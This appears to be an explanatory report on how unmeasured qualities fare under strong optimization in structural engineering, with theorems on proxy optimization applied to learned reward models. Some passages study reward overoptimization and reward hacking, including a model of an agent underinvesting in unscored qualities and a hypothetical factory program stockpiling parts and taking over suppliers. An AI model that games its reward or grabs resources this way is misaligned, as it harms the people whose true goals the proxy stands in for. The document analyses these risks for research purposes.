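# Which unmeasured design qualities survive strong optimization in engineering, and what this predicts for learned reward models

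## What an optimizer is told, and what it is not told

Optimization is the search for the design with the best score on some numerical measure. Engineers use it to shape wings and brackets, compiler writers to shorten programs, and AI developers to train language models. Someone has to write the measure down before the search starts, and it always leaves things out. For example, a wing's drag at cruising speed doesn't measure how well the wing works during landing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a search will often push the variables missing from its measure to extreme values, which would be a problem when training a powerful AI system on an incomplete measure. Engineers have run strong searches on incomplete measures for decades, so we can check his argument against their results.

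### A bracket with one score

An engineer wants to make the stiffest possible bracket from one kilogram of metal. The bracket sticks out from a wall and carries a weight at its free end. A program divides the available space into small cells and adjusts how much metal goes into each.

The *objective*, or score, is the number the program has to raise or lower. For stiffness, engineers usually take compliance, which is the load multiplied by the distance the loaded point moves, so that a lower number means a stiffer part. A *constraint* is a condition that every accepted design must meet, whatever its score; in this case, the one kilogram. The *search space* is the set of designs the program is able to express and try. That means every arrangement of metal in those cells and nothing else, so the program will never propose a second material or a supporting cable. With x as the list of cell densities,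 f as the load and u(x) as the displacement it causes, the whole problem is:

minimize f · u(x), subject to mass(x) ≤ 1 kg

*Optimization strength* is how far the search can push the score. It grows with the number of free variables, the number of candidates and the length of the run. A bracket with three adjustable thicknesses is unlikely to yield a surprising design. In *Topology Optimization for Manufacturing with Accessible Support Structures*, Mirzendehdel, Behandish and Nelaturi (2021) gave their program about 80,000 cells for a jet-engine bracket.

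The formula contains only one load, so how the part handles a sideways knock doesn't affect its score. Performance under conditions the optimizer never sampled is called *off-design performance*. The formula also has no term for whether a cutting tool can reach the surfaces that need finishing. Nor does it have one for fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loading, which can break a part at a load it would easily survive once. Resistance to sideways knocks, access for machining and resistance to fatigue are all *unmeasured qualities*, properties people want in the design that appear in neither the objective nor the constraints.

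Compliance is also a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what the engineer wants, presumably a bracket that holds the weight for twenty years. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write the goal as G(s) and the proxy as M(s) for each possible state s. They represent selection as keeping only the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c, so raising c is one way to optimize harder. In their account, how much any gap between M and G matters depends on how much power goes into optimizing M.

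Even an obvious requirement can be missing from the problem an optimizer is given. Martins and Ning (2022) warn in *Engineering Design Optimization* that an optimizer tends to exploit any weakness in the formulation. In their example, a program minimizes the weight of a structure. Without a lower bound on thickness, it arrives at a negative thickness, which gives a negative weight.

### Four outcomes

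An unmeasured quality can be guaranteed, carried along, left to drift or traded away. These are this report's own labels for comparing cases from different fields, not a standard engineering classification.

A quality is *guaranteed* if every design in the search space has it, or if a theorem proves that the optimum has it. For example, if each cell of a bracket must be either empty or filled with the same titanium alloy, every candidate design resists rust.

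A quality is *carried along* if it improves because it shares a cause with the score. For example, a tight corner in a bracket worsens both peak stress and fatigue properties. In *Bracket — Stress Optimization with Fatigue Evaluation*, a worked example from the simulation software maker COMSOL, the program lowered peak stress by enlarging the radius of a rounded corner, and a separate analysis afterwards found better fatigue properties too.

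A quality is *left to drift* if it does not affect the score and so takes whatever value is common among high-scoring designs. Symmetry can behave this way. In *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume*, De Weer and Deckers (2026) studied a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end. For a beam twice as long as it was high, an asymmetric six-bar layout and a symmetric eight-bar layout both came within 1% of the best compliance found, over a wide range of material volumes, so a program could return either.

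A quality is *traded away* if giving it up raises the score. In *Stress-constrained continuum topology optimization*, Amir (2016) made an L-shaped bracket as stiff as possible for a fixed amount of material, which left a severe concentration of stress at the inner corner. He then added a limit on permanent deformation. The program rounded the corner and stiffened the bars that met there, and the new bracket took about 42% more load before it began to yield. Amir reports that it lost 13% of its stiffness, though his tabulated values give about 11%. When the load was at the middle of the end face, the limit raised the yield load by 72% and reduced stiffness by 23%. The stiffest design had therefore traded away a lot of strength for fairly little stiffness.

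Amir's method can also help distinguish drift from trade, by imposing the missing quality as a constraint and measuring how much the score worsens. *Multi-constrained 3D topology optimization via augmented topological level-set* (2022) describes a bicycle crank arm whose performance barely fell when a casting requirement was added, which looks like drift. Mirzendehdel's team studied the temporary supports that hold up a part during metal printing and that a milling tool must later remove. When they optimized the jet-engine bracket for stiffness alone, the tool could not reach 5 to 9% of the support volume. Making all of it reachable raised compliance by 10 to 11% in each of three build directions. The increase was 2% for a drone frame and ranged from 12% to a factor of ten for a simple 3D beam, depending on the build direction and the angles from which the tool could approach.

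These performance losses are rough estimates, because such programs find a local optimum and cannot guarantee the best design overall. In a 2D version of the beam, compliance rose from 1.37 to 1.62 times the unconstrained value when Mirzendehdel and colleagues allowed the tool eight directions instead of two, even though extra directions should never make the best design worse. A loss of a few percent could easily be noise.

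The label therefore applies to a quality in a particular problem. After De Weer and Deckers doubled the length of their beam, no symmetric design came within 0.5% of the best when material filled between roughly 30 and 65% of the space. The label also depends on how much of the quality people want. *Finite Strain Topology Optimization with Nonlinear Stability Constraints* (2023) reports an L-bracket that stayed stable up to its target load without a stability requirement, but requiring a larger margin reduced its stiffness.

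Whether a quality drifts or is traded away affects which remedies work. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, a 1982 paper on land-use planning, points out that a problem often has many plans that score nearly the same but differ drastically, some of them much better on issues outside the model. It proposes generating several good plans that differ as much as possible and letting people choose. This works for a quality that drifts, but not for one that the score penalizes. *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* had already raised the possibility that the best plan may be among those the model ranks as inferior.

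### How a reward model is made and used

Because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, AI developers train a *learned reward model*, a neural network that learns from human or expert judgements to score outputs, and use its score as an objective. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the standard procedure into four stages. Developers first train a language model on example answers, then collect preferences, fit the reward model, and finally train the language model to score well on it.

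Each preference example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks come from people, from a language model with careful instructions, or from both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). They are judgments, unlike the results of a physics simulation, and reasonable annotators disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

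Fitting the network requires some assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives in two steps. Each answer i has a hidden strength pᵢ, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into sigmoid(rᵢ − rⱼ), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the network to minimize, over all pairs,

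loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two answers get equal scores, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is one half, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

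Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest r. The language model does not change, and a larger n makes the search stronger. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that the same procedure can also produce preference data if a trusted judge picks the answers. In reinforcement learning, the program adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Longer training or a lighter penalty makes the search stronger.

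The terms used for the bracket also apply here, with r as the objective and all the text the model can produce as the search space. But compliance follows from physics, while r is a network's estimate of a pattern in people's choices. A quality can therefore be missing from r because the judges never weighed it, or because they did but the data didn't show it. If both answers in every pair are polite, politeness can't explain any of the choices, so the data give the network no basis for rewarding it. To detect such gaps, experimenters often withhold from the optimizer a second, more trusted score, the *gold reward*, which represents what people really want. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy, r, keeps improving while the gold reward falls.

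### Three checks on every case

Stories about optimized designs are easy to misread, as one real bracket shows. In 2013, GE and the engineering website GrabCAD held a public contest to redesign the titanium bracket that crews use to lift a jet engine. Mirzendehdel and colleagues later used the same part.

A quality is evidence of survival only if it was absent from both the score and the constraints. The brackets in *SimJEB*, a collection of entries to GrabCAD's *GE jet engine bracket challenge*, all have the same four bolt holes (Whalen, Beyene and Mueller, 2021), but the rules required them. It is less clear whether stiffness was an unmeasured quality. Entrants had to find the lowest mass that would bear four loads, given a stated yield strength and no limit on bending. Yet GE (2013) praised the winner for combining stiffness with light weight, and Whalen and colleagues list displacement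 among the contest's objectives. Durability was not part of the mass score either, but GrabCAD told entrants that the final-round judges would consider it, so a durable finalist would be weak evidence that durability survives when it is left out of the objective.

How much an optimizer appears to improve a design depends on what the design is compared with. The winning bracket weighed 327 grams and the original 2,033, a cut of 84%. But the original dated from before 3D printing was an option, and GrabCAD described such parts as not fully optimized, so part of the 84% cut came from excess weight in the old bracket. The comparison matters for unmeasured qualities too. An optimized part may have better fatigue life than a badly designed predecessor but much worse fatigue life than a part of equal weight whose designer had considered fatigue. Amir's comparison is more informative because both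 of his brackets came from the same program and used the same material, and only the limit on deformation differed.

Some failed designs may have been discarded before anyone reported them. The contest drew nearly 700 entries. Judges picked ten by simulation, GE printed and loaded those ten, and one broke, so the nine-in-ten survival rate applies only to the shortlist. Whalen and colleagues report that they began with 635 design files and ended with 381, mostly because the rest had faulty geometry or the meshing and simulation software could not process them. They found all six of their shape families among the best compromises between mass and stiffness, which is good evidence of drift, but only among the shapes that remained.

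Engineers discard failures in ordinary practice too, and less visibly. According to Martins and Ning, a first formulation is unlikely to yield a valid and practical design, so engineers inspect the result, add a constraint or change the objective, and run the program again. Suppose a team tries ten formulations, drops the six whose brackets crack and publishes the other four. Readers will see only sound brackets and may credit the optimizer with a quality that came from the engineers' choices. The bias can also run the other way, because spectacular failures are more interesting to report than ordinary successes.

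The evidence in the following sections consists of theorems, unbuilt computed designs, hardware that was built and tested, formally verified software, benchmarks, and training experiments. These kinds of evidence differ most on the third check, because a theorem covers every design that meets its assumptions, while reported antenna tests usually cover only the antenna that worked.

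## Formal models of what happens to omitted variables

Russell (2014) claims in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing a function of n variables will often push some of them to extreme values if its objective depends on only k of them. The variables pushed to extremes are the ones the objective omits. He compares the result to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for instead of what he wanted.

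Optimization pushes an omitted variable in a particular direction only if something connects that variable to the score. The color of a bracket's paint has no effect on its stiffness, so a program that maximizes stiffness doesn't favor any color. The effect also depends on how high the target is. A program running a widget factory might make a few more widgets than usual just by improving the schedule, with little effect on the surrounding town. To make as many widgets as physically possible, it would need all the steel, power and land it could get, including what the town was using.

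A modest target can still be unsafe. If the factory should make 15 widgets a day, a natural score for an output of v is −(v − 15)². The expected score equals minus the variance of v, minus the squared gap between 15 and the average of v. Once the average is right, the program can raise its score only by reducing the variance, which it could keep doing by stockpiling parts or taking over suppliers. *Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a similar example, in which an agent has to put at least four buckets of water in a cauldron. Extra agents and repeated refilling would raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the extreme plan scores higher than the sensible one.

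### A shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that optimizes a proxy omitting some of what people value. A state of the world is a list of attributes s₁, s₂, …, s_L, and people's true utility U increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. A cost function C(s) also increases with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. The robot's proxy increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. The robot moves the world through possible states, and the model assumes that the proxy converges to its highest possible value.

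Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its floor in the final state. Lowering it slightly reduces the cost, because cost rises with every attribute, and leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on it. The robot can then raise a measured attribute slightly without exceeding the budget. That raises the proxy, so the supposed final state did not have the best score.

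This proof requires the omitted attribute to draw on the same limited resource as the measured ones. If lowering the omitted attribute freed nothing, the proof would fail at its second step and the attribute would drift, as paint color does. In the bracket problem from the previous section, metal that resists a sideways knock counts toward the same kilogram as metal that resists the vertical load. Sideways strength is therefore at risk, but titanium's rust resistance is not, because no design can trade it for stiffness.

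Improving some qualities also makes others easier to improve. Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost, a distinction that *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) takes from work on employment contracts. Mild complementarity does not protect an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the robot still gains by lowering the attribute if providing it takes more resources than it saves. An omitted quality survives only if improving it saves at least as much as it takes, as with the larger corner radius that lowered a bracket's peak stress and also improved its fatigue properties.

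Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If each value has a minimum of zero and the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, the search ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a true utility of 14.1. An even split would give 5 of each and a true utility of 20. In the run that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

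An omitted quality does not always fall to its minimum. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, each with diminishing returns. The agent's behavior depends partly on an evaluation score, which covers only some of the qualities, and partly on what its principal wants. Wang and Huang prove that the unmeasured qualities get less effort than they should, but not necessarily none. Suppose there are two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the score covers one of them. If the score has 80% of the influence on the agent, the unmeasured quality gets about 4% of the effort instead of half. It still reaches 28% of its ideal level, because the first units of effort achieve the most.

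That remaining 28% comes entirely from the agent's partial concern for what the principal wants. A bracket program has no such concern and works from its score alone, so the unmeasured quality would get no effort. Wang and Huang also allow for qualities that "free-ride", as when effort on reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. They state, without proof, that this reduces the underinvestment but does not remove it where the correlation is imperfect.

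### When the loss outweighs the gain

An optimum with every omitted attribute at its floor sounds bad, but the gains elsewhere might be worth it. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example in which one can check. There are two features, x and y, and true value is x + y. Both have a floor of zero, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If y is hard to measure and the proxy is therefore x alone, the search ends with x near 4.25 and y near 0, for a total of 4.25.

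Starting from (3, 3), this is a loss, because the total was 6. The loss comes late because the budget has some slack at first, so x can rise to about 3.58 while y stays at 3, which raises the total to 6.58. After that, every gain in x reduces y, at a worsening rate. At (4, 2) the total is back to 6, and y is falling by about 4 units per unit of x. Near the end it falls by 19 units per unit of x. But a search that starts from (2, 2), where the total is 4, ends at the same point with a slightly higher total than it started with.

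Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is about how large the loss can get. It assumes a condition that Neth calls Compactness. This roughly means that if we ignore the floors, the states that meet the cost limit and have a true utility of at least u form a bounded set, whatever the value of u. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. In Neth's example, a floor of −3 for y would bring the final total down to 1.3, and a floor of −10 would bring it to −5.7.

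Neth objects that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak to show that optimizing a proxy does harm, because the floors may not be low enough. The start at (2, 2) meets the condition, but the search still ends in a gain because y cannot fall below zero. With a floor of −0.3, it would end in a small loss. Compactness is too strong because no utility function with a lower bound can satisfy it. If every state is worth at least some amount, the states worth at least that amount include everything within the cost limit, and that set extends forever in the downward directions. Yet replacing x + y with sigmoid(x + y), which stays between 0 and 1, would not change how states are ranked. Optimizing the proxy would lead to the same bad point, but Compactness would no longer hold.

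He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every possible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, this guarantees that the proxy's optimum is not the true optimum. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its floor at the start, and losing that feature would leave every possible state worse than the start. Optimizing the proxy then has to end in a state worse than the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either start, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

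Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain, since it stipulates that losing the feature would be worse than doing nothing. It is still useful because an engineer may be able to judge whether it holds without knowing the whole of U. For a bracket, the condition holds if no design with the lowest possible fatigue life, however stiff, could be as good as the one now in service. Neth points out that Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, not a numerical scale. Neither condition indicates how long the search takes to do harm.

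### Scores that are wrong in other ways

Leaving out a variable is only one way a score can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four types of failure under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimize it.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus independent noise, a very high M is partly luck. When G and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution, a candidate with M = 4 has an expected G of only 2. This shortfall is not harmful, because choosing a still higher M still raises expected G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls it "no Goodhart" when the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. The result can be much worse when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are less rare than under a normal distribution.

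*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the relationship between M and G no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speeds it was built for, so damage rises faster than expected from its readings. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on a measurement changes the relationship behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is windmills built so close together that they slow the wind their builders had counted on. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

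Neth argues that Theorem 1 helps explain why correlations disappear under optimization. Two features may rise and fall together in ordinary states, perhaps because some places have more resources than others. A search that puts the whole budget into one feature will still reduce the other to its minimum.

Errors can also be confined to a few states. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a target has to be before it is safe to optimize. They define an optimizer broadly, as a function that takes a probability distribution over states, a target g and an amount of optimizing power k, and returns a new distribution. When k = 0, the distribution stays the same. More power never lowers the expected value of g, and as k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where g is near its maximum. One example is the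 Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k · g), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Cross and colleagues call a target *catastrophic* if every such optimizer, from every starting distribution, eventually brings expected human value down to its lowest level. In their simplest model, there are finitely many states, people rate each one between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that the target disagrees with people on at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 shows that if people rate no state 1, a catastrophic target can satisfy this guarantee as soon as β allows a single disagreement. One such target copies every human rating except that of the worst state, which it rates 1, so the worst state becomes its only maximum.

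This construction fails if people rate some states a perfect 1, because an optimizer might settle on one of those. By Theorem 4.2, which assumes that people use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic target must also misjudge every perfect state. The guarantee therefore rules out catastrophic targets unless it allows more disagreements than there are perfect states. People who would be fully satisfied with many outcomes can tolerate a less accurate target.

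The paper's example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People rate the four possible states 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. The catastrophic target has the same ratings for the first three states but a rating of 1 for the crash. If all four states start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimizer raises the probability of a crash from 25% to 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. With twenty switches there would be about a million combinations, so a target could match the human ratings on 99.9999% of them and still be catastrophic.

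### Possible and typical failures

Cross and colleagues extend the result to a continuous world and prove that no test of average accuracy is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic target. However small the permitted error, a target with a thin enough spike at the worst state will pass. But these theorems show only that such a target exists. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked target as not particularly natural, and their model has no probability distribution over the targets that training might produce, so it can't be used to calculate how likely one is.

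A lone spike is also hard to find. Suppose a million states score 0.9 and a single disastrous one scores 1. Best-of-n selection among 1,000 random states would pick the disaster about once in a thousand attempts. A Boltzmann optimizer that started with all states equally likely would need a k of about 138 to make the disaster as likely as all the other states combined. The more common danger is presumably an error that covers a wide region, or one that a search can climb toward step by step.

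Omission under a shared budget is more serious in this respect, because Theorem 1 applies to every proxy that leaves out an attribute. The theorem doesn't depend on an unlucky mistake in one place.

A proxy that includes every attribute but gives some of them the wrong weight is harder to classify. Cross and colleagues prove that such a proxy can lead to any point on the frontier, no matter how much people dislike that point. The frontier is the set of states in which one attribute can rise only if another falls. They imagine a restaurant agent that is trained to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction but sacrifices satisfaction completely. This is again a worst-case result. Neth's example gives some idea of milder cases. The table shows where the search ends if the score is x plus some multiple of y.

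| Weight on y in the score | Final x | Final y | True value, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0 (omitted) | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on y loses less than 3% of the best value. The weight has to fall below 1/19 before the result is as bad as leaving y out. These numbers depend on the budget. With a linear budget such as x + y ≤ 5, any weight below 1 would send y to zero. But in problems where each further gain uses more of the budget than the last, even a rough estimate of a quality's importance may be much better than none.

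Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested more typical proxies in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated thousands of small decision problems, including grids, trees and random networks of states. For each problem, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, mixed the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies, and optimized each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell.

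Overoptimization was common in these problems but far from universal. The 19.3% is not an estimate for engineering or for language models, because it depends on how Karwowski and colleagues sampled the rewards and it counts a fall of any size. Their proxies were also random mixtures, whereas an engineer usually leaves out a particular quality because it is hard to measure.

Their explanation of the falls resembles Neth's example. Each policy, or rule for choosing actions, corresponds to a point inside a many-sided solid, and each reward corresponds to a direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise as long as the search moves freely through the interior. When the search reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A larger angle or a longer search makes this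 more likely.

### What an engineer can check

Theorem 1 requires a shared budget, a floor low enough for the loss to matter, and a search that reaches the optimum. Engineers can check all three conditions in a real design problem.

Adding the missing quality as a constraint, as Amir did, is one test for a shared budget. A small loss in the score is weaker evidence of drift than it seems, because restoring a little of a quality that the search has traded away also lowers the score very little. In Neth's example, the search had traded away all of y, yet raising y from 0 to 1 lowers x by only 0.08. Running the unconstrained search several times from different starting designs also helps distinguish the two cases. A drifting quality should be high in some runs and low in others, while one that the search trades away should be low in nearly all of them.

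The floor is the worst value of the quality that the search space and the constraints permit. Engineers raise floors whenever they add a constraint, such as a minimum thickness. Martins and Ning warn about negative thickness, which results when the formulation omits a physical floor. A floor may also be high for reasons unrelated to the optimizer, in which case the theorem still holds but the quality remains acceptable even at its worst value.

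The engineer can partly control whether the search reaches the optimum. From (3, 3), a search on x that stopped anywhere before x = 4 would have done some good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a local version of this for a robot that wastes no resources. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most true utility per unit of cost, any sufficiently small improvement in the proxy also increases true utility. They suggest that people update the proxy as the world changes. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute at some point, and that people used a proxy because the attributes were hard to measure. Cross and colleagues favor systems that limit their own optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one.

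Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in all their test problems, but stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is hard to set when the proxy omits a quality that nobody thought to include.

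## Theorems from engineering: buckling loads and feedback control

The theorems in the previous section cover any omitted variable that competes with the score for a limited resource. Engineers have more specific results about *robustness*, a quality that scores often omit. Robustness is a design's tolerance of differences between the mathematical model and the real object. Buckling theory predicts how much less load a part can carry when it is slightly crooked. In feedback control, a theorem guarantees robustness for one kind of optimal controller, and a counterexample shows that a closely related kind has no such guarantee.

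### Why real shells buckle early

A thin ruler pressed from both ends stays straight until the load is high enough to make it buckle, or bow sideways. The classical buckling load is the load at which a part would buckle if it were perfectly straight and the load were perfectly centered. A program can usually compute it by solving a linear problem, so it is a convenient score or constraint.

Real parts do not always reach the classical buckling load. When engineers began testing thin shells in the early 1900s, many buckled at as little as a quarter of it, as Hutchinson and Koiter recount in *Postbuckling Theory*. Columns and flat plates had come much closer to their classical loads. The difference lies in what happens just after buckling. A flat plate that has started to buckle can take still more load, so a small dent does little harm. A thin cylinder squeezed from its ends can take less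 load the further it buckles. A slight dent makes it deform from the start, and the load it can carry peaks below the classical value. Engineers call such a structure *imperfection-sensitive*.

Warner Koiter derived the size of the loss in his doctoral thesis, which he wrote in the wartime Netherlands and published in 1945. His best-known result covers structures that have a single buckling shape, buckle equally readily in either direction, and carry less load afterwards. For a small imperfection of size d in that shape,

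fraction of load lost ≈ (c · d)^(2/3)

where c is a constant for the structure. The exponent makes small imperfections surprisingly harmful. Reducing d to an eighth of its size still leaves a quarter of the loss.

In *A Survey of Some Buckling Problems*, Budiansky and Hutchinson (1966) measure sensitivity with a coefficient b, which is negative if the load falls after buckling. A shell with b = −1 is about as sensitive as the squeezed cylinder. For such a shell, Koiter's formula predicts that a dent one-tenth of the shell's thickness in depth lowers the buckling load by about a third. At b = −0.1, the same dent lowers it by about 17%.

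A designer who looks only at the classical load can therefore overrate an improvement. A cylinder with stiffening ribs on the outside can have twice the classical load of one with the same ribs on the inside. But Budiansky and Hutchinson calculated that outside ribs generally make the cylinder much more sensitive to imperfections, so a real cylinder may lose part of the gain. For some proportions, neither arrangement is very sensitive, so the advantage of outside ribs is dependable.

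### Failure modes that coincide

A thin-walled column can fail by bowing along its whole length or by wrinkling locally in its walls. Suppose the walls would wrinkle at 100 tonnes and the whole column would bow at 150. The designer can rearrange the metal to strengthen the walls, though this makes the column less resistant to bowing, perhaps until both failures occur at 120. As long as the two loads differ, some metal is being used to prevent a failure that would not happen first. An optimizer that maximizes the classical buckling load for a fixed weight will therefore often make the two loads equal.

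The two failures then make each other worse. As the column starts to bow, compression increases on one side, where the wall is already close to wrinkling. A wrinkled wall is less stiff, which lets the column bow further. Two buckling modes that are harmless when their loads are far apart can be highly unstable in combination.

Hutchinson and Koiter hoped that research on this interaction would end the "naive approach" of equalizing local and overall buckling stresses. Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt, who wrote two standard books on elastic stability, gave similar warnings. One of their examples is the lattice column, a tall framework of thin bars, which is very sensitive to imperfections when the individual bars and the whole column buckle at about the same load.

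In an optimized truss, dozens of bars may reach their buckling loads together. In *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members*, Peek and Triantafyllidis developed a method to find the pattern of imperfections that weakens such a truss most. For bars that are slightly bent or joined slightly off-center, they again found that the loss of strength grows as the two-thirds power of the size of the imperfection. They also mention a lattice dome in Bucharest that failed at about 40% of its theoretical load. The dome shows how sensitive these structures can be, but it is evidence about optimization only if its designers had made the buckling loads coincide.

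Tests on optimized parts are more direct. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001) compressed five aluminum panels, whose designs had been optimized by a program based on the classical theory, until they collapsed. Buckling modes interacted significantly in every panel, and the tests revealed a violent, unpredictable failure that combined overall buckling with buckling of the stiffeners. Because the tests included only optimized panels, they can't show how much optimization contributed.

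### A column worked through

*On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) uses a simple model in which the loss is easy to calculate. A rigid bar of length L, with a square cross-section of width b, stands on a hinge with a spring that resists leaning. The spring represents the bending stiffness of a real column, and its resistance levels off as the metal yields. Without yielding, the column could carry slightly more load after it began to lean, and a small tilt would matter little.

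The cost of the column is its yield strength times its cross-sectional area times its length. There are two constraints. The column must not buckle elastically below the design load, and the metal must not yield in plain compression below it. The slimmest design that meets both constraints at the lowest cost reaches the two limits together. If it starts with a tilt of t₀ and leans to an angle t, the load it can support, as a fraction of the design load, is

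tanh(a(t − t₀)) / (a sin t), with a = 4L/b

Like the spring, tanh rises almost in proportion to small inputs and levels off at 1. If t₀ is zero, the fraction approaches 1 as t approaches zero, so a perfect column carries its full design load.

If L/b = 10, then a = 40. With a tilt of 0.001 radian, or one millimeter per meter of height, the column supports 79% of its design load at a lean of 0.005 radian, 86% at 0.0106 and 80% at 0.02. The peak is 86%, so a tilt too small to see reduces the column's strength by 14%. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

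| L/b | Metal strength | Initial tilt (radians) | Load lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | as designed | 0.001 | 14% |
| 20 | as designed | 0.001 | 20% |
| 10 | doubled | 0.001 | 9% |
| 10 | as designed | 0.000125 | 4% |

In the last row, a tilt one-eighth as large still causes more than a quarter of the original loss, close to what Koiter's law predicts. The slimmer column loses more because it yields at a smaller lean.

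Doubling the metal's strength doubles the cost. Widening the column works better because cost depends on strength times area, so a wider column of weaker metal can cost the same. According to the formula, a column about 4% wider would carry the full design load despite the tilt, at no extra cost, though it would use 8% more metal. Choosing the slimmest design therefore saved a little metal but lost 14% of the column's strength.

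These figures are optimistic because the formula ignores that metal under heavy compression has less strength left for bending, an effect Kouhia and colleagues found to be significant. Once it is included, the wider column needs more strength as well as more width, so robustness also costs money. They conclude that higher yield strength increases imperfection sensitivity, but the simple formula gives the opposite result for a column of fixed width.

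### What it costs to restore the robustness

Larger computed designs show a similar loss. In *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, Ferrari and Sigmund (2025) optimized the stiffness of a compressed column by distributing a fixed amount of material among 1,504 possible bars. When they minimized only compliance (the inverse of stiffness), the classical buckling load of the truss version fell to 16% of its value in the uniform starting design. Requiring the buckling load to stay at or above its starting value made compliance only 2% higher than it was without that requirement.

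The new truss met the requirement by the classical calculation. But when Ferrari and Sigmund simulated a sideways push of one-thousandth of the main load, it failed at 90% of its predicted buckling load. When they required twice the starting value, the truss failed at 88% of its prediction. The original truss, designed with no buckling requirement, had exceeded its prediction. Constraining the classical load had made it a less reliable predictor of when the truss would fail.

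The buckling requirement was still worth adding. Even with the push, and despite its relative loss of strength, the 90% truss carried more than five times as much as the truss without the requirement.

Ferrari and Sigmund then constrained how the load changed just after buckling. The truss now exceeded its predicted load even with the sideways push, but its compliance was 20.5% higher than that of the stiffest truss. The increase was 37.4% for a version with rigid joints. These percentages overstate how much compliance the robustness itself added, because the new truss also had a classical buckling load nearly four times the required minimum. By the test in the first section, robustness was being traded away rather than merely drifting.

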